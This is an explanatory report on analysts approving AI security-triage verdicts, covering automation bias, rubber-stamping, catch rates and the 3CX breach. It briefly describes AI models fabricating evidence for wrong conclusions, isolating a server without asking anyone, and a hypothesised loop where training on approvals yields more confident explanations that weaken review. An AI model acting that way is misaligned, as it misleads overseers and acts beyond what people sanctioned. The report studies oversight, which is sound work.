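# Rubber-stamping and wrong acceptances when security analysts approve AI triage verdicts

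## How an AI verdict reaches an analyst for approval

Alert triage means deciding which warnings from an organisation's security software to close and which to investigate. Until recently, analysts made most of these decisions themselves. In 2026, many teams have an AI system, usually built on a large language model, judge a warning first, and then ask an analyst to approve the verdict before it takes effect. The analyst is there to stop the AI's mistakes, but one who approves too readily stops none of them, and that approval can look the same in the records as a careful one.

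### Alerts, and why most of them are harmless

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for signs of attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that SOCs most commonly have 2 to 10 people, although 79% run around the clock.

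An alert is a notice from a security tool that some activity may be an attack. Some tools monitor individual laptops and servers, others monitor network traffic, and a central system collects their records and applies detection rules. A large organisation has hundreds or thousands of these rules, each describing a pattern that attackers tend to produce, such as a burst of failed logins. Ordinary employees also produce many of these patterns.

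Even a very good detection rule gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, a point Ndichu and colleagues credit to Stefan Axelsson. Suppose, for illustration, that a company sees a million logins a day, 10 of them by attackers. A rule that flags all 10, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary logins, raises about 1,010 alerts, of which roughly 1% are real. If the rule wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, false alarms would still outnumber attacks by about ten to one.

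*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues, who counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at one working SOC. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attack attempts that did not lead to a compromise. In 49% of cases, the rule had matched correctly, but the activity had a business reason.

### How many alerts nobody investigates

Nobody keeps an authoritative count of alerts across the industry. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, gives reported volumes ranging from a few hundred to well over ten thousand a day and notes that no standard benchmark exists. Most recent figures come from companies that sell AI for this work and benefit when the backlog looks large.

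Crogl, one of those companies, commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 practitioners in North America. CIO Dive reported on the survey, and TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) gives the results in more detail. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, where Kohgadai is director of product marketing. Dropzone AI, also a seller, ran a survey that *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) covered in November. The SANS Institute is a training body, but TandemTrace sponsored its paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026).

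| Reported by | Who collected or published the figures | Alerts per day | Never investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpective | Ponemon Institute, for Crogl (sells AI security tools) | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Kohgadai | Prophet Security (sells AI triage) | about 100 at the median organisation; mean near 1,000 | 28% on average; median 22% |
| Kelly | Dropzone AI (sells AI triage) | no figure | 55% |
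| Fuchs | SANS Institute (training body), with a sponsor | more than 3,000 | nearly half, in many organisations |

The gap between 100 and 4,330 exists partly because a few very large environments in the Prophet survey pull its mean to ten times the median. There is also no clear trend in the share of alerts left uninvestigated. That share was 40% in Prophet's previous survey, described in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025), but the respondents may have been different. Across the surveys, a sizeable part of the queue gets no human attention. In the 2026 Prophet survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it put customer data at risk or disrupted the business.

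The backlog is unsurprising given how long alerts take to investigate and how few analysts many SOCs have. *SherAgent* (2026) found in a user study that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. The SANS Institute calculates that, at 10 minutes each, 4,500 alerts a day would keep nearly 94 full-time analysts busy without a break. Kohgadai reports that 35% of SOCs in the 2026 Prophet survey had fewer than ten full-time analysts and 22% had more than 100.

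### One login, from detection to closed ticket

In an invented example, an accounts clerk signs in to the company's email from Leeds at 9:00, and the same account signs in from Jakarta at 10:30. The experimental triage system in *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) checks whether two such logins are more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for anyone to have made the trip. The Jakarta login meets both conditions, so an alert appears in the queue.

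The login could be innocent. The clerk may be using a VPN, a service that routes traffic through a server elsewhere and so makes a login appear to come from another country. But somebody else may have the clerk's password.

The AI system next gathers evidence. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how one commercial product does this. The agent waits five minutes by default so that late records can arrive, then makes a first assessment. If the alert looks low-risk, the investigation ends there. Otherwise the agent looks up the internet address in threat-intelligence databases, checks when the organisation first saw it, searches for related network traffic and retrieves what is already in the case file. It then runs further searches to fill any gaps. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average. Wei and colleagues' system, which divides the work among several cooperating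 AI agents, takes a median of about two and a half minutes per alert. Its login records include the location, internet provider and operating system, and whether each is new for that account.

Access to the logs can greatly affect the verdict. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* covers an experiment by the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Four language models read an alert and a summary of the network logs, and none identified a malicious case. When the same models could choose queries and read the results, their average accuracy on malicious cases rose to 93%. The test used a single attack scenario, and GPT-5-mini was so cautious that it marked every harmless case as uncertain, which in practice would send every false alarm to a person.

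The verdict comes with a written explanation. Google's agent labels the alert a true or false positive, gives its confidence level, and explains how it reached the conclusion. It might label the clerk's alert a false positive with high confidence because the address belongs to a commercial VPN provider, the login passed the second security check, and the browser is the kind the clerk normally uses. The same evidence would also fit an attacker who had tricked the clerk into approving the second check and was using a VPN and a common browser. To tell the two apart, an analyst would have to check something the explanation leaves out, such as whether the Jakarta session was later used to set up a rule forwarding the clerk's mail.

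In the next step, approval, the analyst must accept or change the verdict before it takes effect. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes a playbook (a prewritten sequence of automated steps) that pauses and shows the analyst a question, such as "Is this activity expected for this user role?" Answering yes marks the alert as a false positive, and answering no escalates it. In the guide's worked example, the analyst reads the agent's summary and then selects an answer without first searching the underlying logs.

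Rejecting an AI verdict can take more clicks than accepting it. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* describes how an analyst overrides a verdict in its product. The analyst opens the alert's details, reads the findings, picks a different verdict from a list, enters a reason or leaves it blank when prompted, and presses Submit. The system logs the override.

The analyst answers yes, and the playbook closes the ticket. The record shows that a person approved the verdict, but it may not include what they looked at before approving it.

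### Three places to put the analyst

The clerk's case assumed that an analyst approves every verdict. Several vendors support this arrangement. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Accuracy* (2025) announced a field that shows the analyst a suggested classification, benign or malicious, alongside the supporting information. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* describes agents that deliver the verdict and leave the final decision to a person. But requiring approval for every verdict brings back the volume problem. The average organisation in the Ponemon survey has seven staff for its 4,330 alerts. If all seven spent eight hours a day only approving verdicts, each alert would get about 47 seconds.

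A team can instead auto-close the benign verdicts and show analysts only the malicious ones. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it judges the alert malicious. Analysts can change a classification later, but the workflow doesn't require them to review the closed alerts. As of May 2026, the agent was generally available for emails that users report as suspicious, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. The identity alerts included password-guessing attacks but not logins flagged just for coming from an unusual country.

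In Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, auto-closing is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, it closes only alerts the AI judges to be false positives with confidence above a threshold the customer sets. Elastic advises enabling it one detection rule at a time, after comparing the AI's verdicts with those of the team's own analysts. CrowdStrike (2025) also lets customers set when automated actions occur. The dispute over whether to allow auto-closing centres on wrong benign verdicts, which no analyst sees before the alert closes.

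Even where analysts can see every alert, a vendor's advice may steer them towards certain verdicts. Stellar Cyber recommends prioritizing alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive, but also recommends regularly reviewing those marked as false positives or inconclusive. A team with time for only the first recommendation would leave the alerts marked as false positives unreviewed, much as if it had turned on auto-closing.

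The remaining option is to check a sample of alerts after they are closed. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that analysts at Intezer, which sells an AI triage service, evaluate a random 5% of the alerts its system processes. Intezer sent only 3.81% of alerts back to customers' own teams in 2024. At that rate, a customer with 1,000 alerts a day would have about 38 to review. Any alert wrongly closed by the system would have a one-in-twenty chance of being in Intezer's sample. Dropzone AI also samples finished investigations, using standards that manufacturers developed for inspecting batches of goods. The practice is older than language models. Peters and Hencinski (2021) described analysts at the security company Expel sampling their SOC's daily output to judge its quality.

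This kind of sampling measures how well the AI performs. It can lead someone to reopen a case, but it cannot prevent the first closure.

### What teams had in place in 2026

Adoption figures vary with the question asked. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Some of the remaining use comes from individual analysts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* quotes the SANS report as saying that analysts pick up AI tools by themselves, often with no organisational rules on how to validate the results. Ponemon found AI in 57% of the organisations that have a SOC. In the Prophet survey, 40% were running it, and in Dropzone AI's survey, 39% were using it in full production.

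The most common check in the Prophet survey was human review of every verdict before closure, which 57% of respondents required. Senior analysts spot-checked a sample at 40%. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, since the survey's shares add up to well over 100%, so some teams presumably do both. The survey gives no separate figure for auto-closing, but 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically, another 13% also allowed medium-risk ones, and none gave it full unsupervised autonomy.

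Many alerts never get an AI verdict. By default, Stellar Cyber's product analyses only the cases it scores as critical, up to 560 in 24 hours, plus 40 that analysts request. In April 2026, Google Cloud put its agent's typical quota at around 10 investigations an hour per customer, with manual triage for the rest.

### Nominal review, catch rate and overturn rate

A closed ticket can look the same whether the analyst spent ten minutes or two seconds on it, so it helps to have separate terms for a recorded review and a review that could have changed the outcome.

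- **Nominal review**, or rubber-stamping, is review that the record shows as done but that would not have changed a wrong verdict. Example: an analyst approves all 200 verdicts in a shift without checking any, 4 of them are wrong, and the log shows 200 completed reviews.
- **Catch rate** is the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the reviewing analyst overturns. Example: the AI gets 20 verdicts wrong and the analyst changes 5 of those, a catch rate of 25%.
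- **Overturn rate** is the share of all AI verdicts, right or wrong, that the analyst changes. Example: the analyst changes 15 verdicts out of 1,000, an overturn rate of 1.5%.

A team can calculate the overturn rate from its logs. To calculate the catch rate, it also has to know which verdicts were wrong, and the logs do not contain that information. Analysts with the same overturn rate can have very different catch rates. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong and that two analysts each review the full set and change 15 verdicts, an overturn rate of 1.5%. The first analyst changes 15 wrong verdicts, for a catch rate of 75%. The second changes 5 wrong verdicts and 10 that were right, for a catch rate of 25%.

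## Missed detections and wrong acceptances

A catch rate covers only the wrong verdicts that an analyst sees. It leaves out attacks that get through because the AI closed the alert by itself or because no tool raised one. Psychologists studying airline cockpits in the 1990s made the same distinction. They used "omission error" for overlooking a problem because the automated aid did not raise it, and "commission error" for following the aid's explicit but wrong advice. In alert triage, an omission error is a missed detection and a commission error is a wrong acceptance.

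### Experiments with pilots and students

The terms come from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues. Their 1996 paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, traced both errors to automation bias, in which people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing the evidence themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the bias through these two errors and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

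In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly simulated flights in a computerised cockpit. Some automated functions failed without warning, and the pilots missed about 55% of those failures.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how experimenters tested pilots for commission errors with a false engine fire warning. Before the flight, they reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the display showed the false warning, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Analysts who say they always check the evidence before approving a verdict may also be sincere but mistaken about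 what they do.

The cockpit study could not show how many of the failures the pilots would have missed without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared performance with and without automation by giving a computer aid to half of 80 students. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the right button. There were 100 such events over eight trials. The aid announced events and indicated which button to press. It was right 88 times, silent 6 times and wrong 6 times. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

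| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid silent (6 events) | missed 41% | missed 3% |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | followed 65% | no instruction to follow |
| Aid right (88 events) | answered 94% correctly | answered 82% correctly |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct on average | 83.7 correct on average |

Both groups faced the same six silent events, so the gap between 41% and 3% is the effect of having an aid. The 65% has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions. Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one.

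The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so overconfidence in it does not explain these results. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid also raised the students' total score, but it did harm on 12 events in 100. The gain outweighs that harm if every event matters equally, but not if those 12 include the only attack of the month.

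The rates themselves don't apply to security work. A student could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, and the gauge was never wrong. An analyst may have to search another system for evidence, which may fit both an innocent login and a stolen password.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's account

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that both errors come from how people divide their attention. People doing several tasks at once give less attention to a task covered by an automated aid, so when the aid misses something, they miss it too.

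Wrong advice can get past a person in more than one way. Take the login from Jakarta to the accounts clerk's email, which the AI wrongly judged benign. An attacker has set up a rule that forwards the clerk's mail, and three analysts all approve the verdict:

- One reads the AI's explanation and never opens the mail log.
- Another opens the log and scrolls past the forwarding rule without taking it in.
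- A third notices the rule, but decides that the clerk must have created it, because the AI judged the login harmless.

An analyst may not look at the evidence against an AI verdict, may look at it without processing it, or may give it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey count all three as failures of attention in a broad sense. An interface that made analysts open the log before approving would help only in the first case. In the other two, the analyst has already opened the log, and a record of their clicks would look like careful review.

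The review found that both experts and novices made both errors, and that practice and instructions did not prevent them, which suggests that wrong acceptances are not just beginners' mistakes. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and so encourages managers to respond with more training or new procedures. They argue that several mechanisms can lead a person to miss what an alerting system missed.

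### The two errors in an alert queue

Two facts about a wrong verdict matter here: whether an analyst saw it before it took effect, and in which direction it was wrong.

| What the AI did | AI wrongly judged an attack benign | AI wrongly judged harmless activity malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Said nothing, auto-closed or acted alone | Missed detection: an intruder goes unnoticed | Automatic overreaction: the AI cuts off a healthy server |
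| Stated a verdict, which an analyst approved | Wrong acceptance: an intruder goes unnoticed, with an approval on file | Wrong acceptance: an analyst cuts off a healthy server |

An AI triage system can wrongly close an alert as benign without an analyst seeing it. For example, an intruder uses a contractor's account to copy payroll files at two in the morning. The AI mistakes the traffic for the nightly backup and closes the alert, and the copying continues for three weeks.

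Labels from other security tools can contribute to this kind of mistake. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that, of the laptops, servers and other endpoints that live scans found infected, 51% had already been marked "mitigated" by their monitoring software. A team that automatically closed alerts based on that label would have closed the alerts for these infected machines. The figure isn't the label's overall error rate, because it leaves out machines that really were clean.

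**The AI acts alone on a wrong malicious verdict.** The IT department installs an inventory tool on a server, and the tool contacts 400 machines in ten minutes. An intruder mapping the network would do much the same, so the AI isolates the server without asking anyone. The aviation terms don't fit this case well because no person followed any advice. The remedy is to limit what the AI may do alone.

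In some cases, the AI wrongly judges an alert benign and the analyst approves the verdict. For example, the AI judges the clerk's Jakarta login harmless, and the analyst agrees. The attacker reads the clerk's mail for a week and then sends a customer an invoice with new bank details.

In some wrong acceptances, the AI states that harmless activity is malicious and the analyst approves the verdict. For example, a supplier moves its service to a new internet address, and the company's payment server starts sending encrypted data there. The AI calls this data theft and recommends isolating the server. The analyst approves, and card payments stop for two hours. This case is the closest equivalent to the false engine fire.

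People usually notice a wrong malicious verdict quickly, because something they need stops working. A wrong benign verdict prompts no complaints and may go unnoticed until stolen data turns up. A team that judges its AI by the mistakes people report will therefore tend to find it too cautious, regardless of how often it makes each kind of mistake.

The table leaves out alerts that nobody has time to investigate. An attack among them also goes unnoticed, but not because an automated aid misled anyone.

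### Approving a wrong benign verdict

The clerk's case is hard to classify. It is a wrong acceptance because the analyst accepted an explicit verdict that was wrong, but as with a missed detection, nobody noticed the attack.

Under the original definitions, approving a benign verdict on a real attack could count as either a commission error or an omission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and her colleagues as defining a commission error as inappropriately following an aid's "directive or announcement". "False positive, high confidence" is an announcement, so approving it would be a commission error. Skitka's wording is "directive or warning". A benign verdict is not a warning, but advice to close the ticket is still a directive. The 1996 definition of an omission error covers people who fail to notice a problem because the aid fails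 to inform them of it, which is also the case when an AI calls an attack harmless.

The question did not arise in the early laboratory work because the students' aid never announced that all was well. Its errors were either staying silent about a real event or telling the students to respond to one that had not happened. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, had the same gap. Its software either failed to warn about a dangerous prescription or warned about a safe one. When the software gave no warning, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group working without it. They also acted on false warnings. A missing warning may have reassured them, but it came with no reasons, whereas an AI triage system that misses an attack often supplies a paragraph explaining why the activity is harmless.

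Later sources classify such cases differently. *Do you avoid Automation Bias?*, a guidance page from the software company SSW, gives the example of a programmer who ships flawed code because an AI review approved it. SSW calls this an omission error because the system did not flag the problem. By the same rule, approving the clerk's login would also be an omission error.

Some medical researchers use a narrower test. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, draws on a proposal to count commission errors only where a person first judged the case correctly and then changed their answer to follow wrong output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that read medical images, and counts only cases that the agent answered correctly with no tool available. This test helps separate the effect of bad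 advice from the difficulty of the case, because it excludes cases that the person would have got wrong anyway.

The test requires a judgement made before the person sees the advice, and most approval steps don't produce one. An analyst who opens the clerk's ticket, for example, sees the AI's verdict first. A security team that used the narrow definition would therefore find no commission errors, however many wrong verdicts its analysts approved. To apply the definition, the team would have to ask analysts for their own verdict on at least some alerts before showing them the AI's.

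For a security team, it is more useful to classify errors by cause and record the outcome separately. The clerk's case is then a wrong acceptance that led to a missed attack. Calling it a missed detection would hide that a person had the alert open and approved the verdict.

Records still need to distinguish wrong reassurance from false alarms, because wrong reassurance may be harder to catch. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that security analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those working without it.

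An experiment on AI models suggests one reason. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of them false. A false note that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the check and found it.

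These were models rather than people, so the result is only a hint about analysts, though the explanation is plausible for people too. An analyst who is told that a server is sending data to a criminal's address has something specific to check, while one who is told that nothing is wrong has to think of the evidence that would contradict it.

### Whether anyone looked

The choice of label affects what a team does after an attack gets through. Suppose a team discovers that it closed ten attacks as harmless over the past year. If the AI auto-closed all ten, no analyst ever saw the evidence, and having people review some of those alerts could have caught a few. If analysts approved all ten, human approval was already in place, and requiring it for more alerts would add to the workload that may have caused the problem.

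Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The task again included six silent failures and six wrong instructions. Some students were told only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. Others were told they must check. Another group also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

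Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt measurably changed either type of error. Students told that they must check followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, which was not reliably better than the 3.84 among those who knew only that they could check. The group that had learned about the two types of error followed 2.59. None of the remedies affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

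The result for pairs is limited evidence against a second reviewer, because the two students shared one display and the second also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A second analyst who investigates independently and has no other work might do better. But the "Verify" prompt closely resembles a reminder beside an approval button, and the experiment gives no reason to expect such a reminder to help much.

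Training cut wrong acceptances by about a third compared with the usual instructions but did not change missed detections. A team that gave its analysts similar training and then counted all missed attacks together might see little change and drop the training, even though it had reduced wrong acceptances.

Feeling accountable may help reduce both missed detections and wrong acceptances. In studies that Mosier and colleagues described in 1996, students and commercial pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors than those who did not. People who were already careful may have been more likely to report feeling accountable, which could explain part of the difference.

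### Rejecting a correct warning

People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing correct automated warnings. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, as opposed to misuse, which is relying too much on an aid. Liu and Gao note that false alarms often cause disuse. In some centres more than 99% of alerts are harmless, so analysts there are used to disbelieving them.

In March 2023, many organisations had this problem with 3CX, which makes business phone software. Attackers had broken into its systems and planted malicious code in its desktop app. 3CX then signed the app with its own certificate and sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

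On 22 March, SentinelOne's security software began raising alerts about the app's behaviour. Customers discussed the alerts on 3CX's support forum. Some suspected a false alarm, and some set their tools to ignore the app. A 3CX employee suggested that they contact SentinelOne. On 29 March, a week after SentinelOne's software had correctly flagged the app, CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity coming from it. 3CX advised customers to uninstall the app the next day.

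The customers had good reasons to doubt the alerts. The app came from a supplier they knew, carried a valid signature, and had arrived through the normal update channel. Security tools sometimes flag legitimate updates, and when many companies get the same alert on the same day, it is natural to suspect a faulty detection rule. In this case, an attack on the supplier explained the pattern equally well.

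SentinelOne's software raised an alert about the problem, but customers dismissed it. Neither aviation term, omission error or commission error, describes this mistake, because the software did not miss the problem and the customers did not follow bad advice. Telling those customers to be more sceptical of their tools would have made things worse.

In a case like the 3CX breach, an AI triage system could lead to a wrong acceptance. The detection tool raises a correct alert, but the AI judges it a false positive because the software has a valid signature, comes from a familiar supplier and arrived in a routine update. An analyst who approves the AI's wrong verdict also dismisses the detection tool's correct warning. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence before an agent closes an alert.

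The AI might instead correctly call the app malicious, but the analyst might decide from experience that it is another false alarm and change the verdict to benign. That would raise the team's overturn rate while letting the attack through.

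## Three views of what the approval step is worth

People who study or run security teams disagree about how many AI mistakes an approving analyst stops. Some think approval works as a safeguard, while others think it turns into a formality. A third group thinks analysts accept most verdicts because most verdicts are right, and this group would let alerts the AI judges benign close without approval. These positions overlap, and some researchers have supplied arguments for more than one.

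### Approval as a working safeguard

The first reason to expect analysts to check AI is that many distrust it. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about language models in security work, from three Reddit cybersecurity forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 58 posts that judged the tools' reliability, 55 were negative, as were 41 of the 47 that discussed letting the tools work unsupervised.

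Much of this distrust came from experience. One poster had asked a model about malware with a made-up name, and the model described it anyway. Another complained that models invent evidence to support a wrong conclusion. A third advised treating the tool like an intern, who may gather information and flag concerns but must not touch anything critical.

The posters were not hostile to AI in general. Of the comments on what the tools could do, 64% were positive, as were 84% of those on efficiency. The posters also seem to have judged products separately. Opinions of Microsoft's Security Copilot were 25 negative to 8 positive, while opinions of unnamed "AI SOC analyst" products were 37 positive to 25 negative. A defender of the approval step could reasonably say that good reviewers are like this, willing to use the tool and ready to find it wrong.

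Analysts may also know things that the AI cannot look up. In the invented case of the accounts clerk, an analyst in the same office might know that accounts staff don't use VPNs, or remember the clerk complaining about an unexpected login request on their phone. Either fact would be reason enough to reject the AI's benign verdict on the Jakarta login. Some of the Reddit posters said that security work depends too much on context for current models to handle alone.

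The remaining argument for the approval step is that it makes analysts accountable for the result. In six posts, practitioners argued that a person must be responsible for decisions with legal, regulatory or financial consequences. One wondered how a company would handle a breach if an "AI employee" had missed something and people were harmed. An analyst who may have to explain an approval has a reason to check the verdict first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists greater accountability among the proposed remedies for automation bias, although the proposals come from work on older, non-AI systems.

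Survey answers also suggest that people do spend time checking. In May 2026, ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them who used AI at work. In its report *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), 63% said they were spending more time reviewing AI outputs than a year earlier, and 65% said they were spending more time deciding when to trust AI recommendations.

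None of this shows that analysts catch wrong verdicts. Nath and colleagues studied opinions and could not verify the posters' jobs. They also warn that Reddit users tend to follow new technology more closely than other practitioners. The pilots in the engine-fire study also believed that a fire warning alone was not enough, yet they shut down an engine on a false one.

Much of the distrust may also come from work other than triage. Of the posts describing tools in active use, 28% concerned scripts and search queries, 26% reports, and only 18% triage and incident response. An analyst who runs a faulty script often sees it fail and learns not to trust the model, but one who accepts a wrong benign verdict finds out only if the attack later comes to light. The newest posts are also more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

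The example of one senior analyst in the study shows how hard it is to tell from analysts' careful attitude whether they review carefully. The analyst's team used a model to summarise alerts but did not let it act, on the principle of "trust but verify". The average time to triage an alert fell from about 45 minutes to less than two. The model may have taken over the slow work of gathering evidence, leaving the analysts to check well in the remaining time, or much of the time saved may previously have been spent checking.

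### Approval as a formality

Even a sceptical analyst may stop checking after enough correct verdicts. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) screened 599 articles for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* and reviewed 48 of them. They argue that automation bias becomes a greater risk as SOCs automate more of their work. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), they add that analysts' skills may decline.

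Tilbury and Flowerday want SOCs to keep human review, with experienced analysts at the centre of the work, and they found support for this across the literature. Their review is good evidence that researchers worry about over-reliance, but it does not report how often analysts accept wrong verdicts.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how review might decline, a problem it calls "oversight saturation". AI agents produce decisions faster than people can examine them. Reviewers begin to trust the outputs and stop forming their own picture of what is happening. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex, and some disengage altogether. Over time they may lose the knowledge needed to judge the outputs.

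Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on long before anything visibly fails. It is especially easy to miss in a SOC because nearly all alerts are harmless. An analyst could approve every benign verdict unread for weeks, and the only visible effect would be a short queue.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the strongest version of the argument, which is that reviewing AI erodes the abilities that reviewing requires, or "oversight degrades the overseer". An analyst who sees the verdict first tends to start from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Spending the day approving investigations also leaves the analyst with less practice at carrying them out. After a year of this, the analyst may open the right log and no longer recognise what is wrong in it.

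The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two relevant studies. In one, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after their workplace introduced AI support. In the other, a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effort finding is relevant to triage software in which rejecting a verdict takes more clicks than accepting it. The attitude finding partly supports the safeguard view, since it suggests that people who are sceptical of AI catch more of its errors.

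Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make the AI worse. Tired analysts might approve a verdict more readily when its explanation is short and confident. If the vendor treats approvals as a sign of quality and trains on them, later versions will write shorter and more confident explanations, which analysts will question even less. The paper presents this as a possible loop and does not show it happening in any product.

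Replacing junior analysts could also weaken review. Nath and colleagues point out that checking an AI's work takes experience, which analysts have traditionally gained from the entry-level tasks that AI is now taking over. One poster's company dismissed all eight of its tier 1 analysts after automating nearly everything they did. In the ISC2 survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, though 53% thought it was creating new kinds of entry-level roles.

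Some people expect the problem to fade as users learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an AI agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is smaller in alert triage, where the analyst judges one verdict at a time. But an approved verdict still takes effect, and an analyst who rarely learns which approvals were wrong has little basis for adjusting their trust.

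Supporters of this view disagree about whether better explanations would help. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend that tools explain their reasoning and show their past accuracy and their confidence in each recommendation. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that users rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can itself be wrong or increase misplaced trust. In the clerk's case, the AI's conclusion could have been wrong even if every statement in its explanation was true, and a clear explanation would have made the wrong conclusion more convincing.

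Review could still become a formality for the ISC2 respondents who spend more time reviewing AI outputs, because their total reviewing time could rise while the time they spend on each output falls. For example, if a team's AI verdicts triple while its reviewing hours double, the average time per verdict falls by a third.

### Someone to blame

A harsher criticism is that a nominal reviewer prevents no errors but gives the organisation somebody to blame for them. In the clerk's case, the attacker eventually sends a customer a false invoice, and the customer pays it. The company opens the ticket and finds an analyst's name on the approval. If that analyst had 47 seconds for each verdict, as the average SOC in the Ponemon survey would allow, the approval was unlikely to prevent the loss, but the analyst would still have to explain it.

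ISC2 asked who answers for the result when an action recommended by AI turns out to be wrong:

| Who the organisation holds accountable | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Human decision-makers | 50% |
| It varies with the severity of the problem | 21% |
| Ambiguous | 10% |
| No clear owner | 8% |

Most of the rest, just over 10% of the sample, had not yet seen an AI recommendation lead to a wrong outcome. Of the respondents outside this group, about 56% said human decision-makers take responsibility.

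The same people often lack the means to judge what they are accountable for. Of them, 24% said their employers often or very often expect them to act on AI security outputs without fully understanding how the AI produced them, and another 40% said this happens sometimes. In *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, Sivesind (2026) sees a dangerous gap between analysts' authority and their accountability, and argues that employers who make analysts carry the risk must also give them training, time and an explicit mandate to slow down and overrule the AI.

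The survey does not prove that companies use reviewers as scapegoats. "Human decision-makers" could include the manager who bought the tool or decided how much to rely on it, and the respondents held many kinds of security jobs. Accountability is also one reason to expect analysts to check carefully. The same policy could make one analyst more careful and only leave another, who has no time to check, open to blame.

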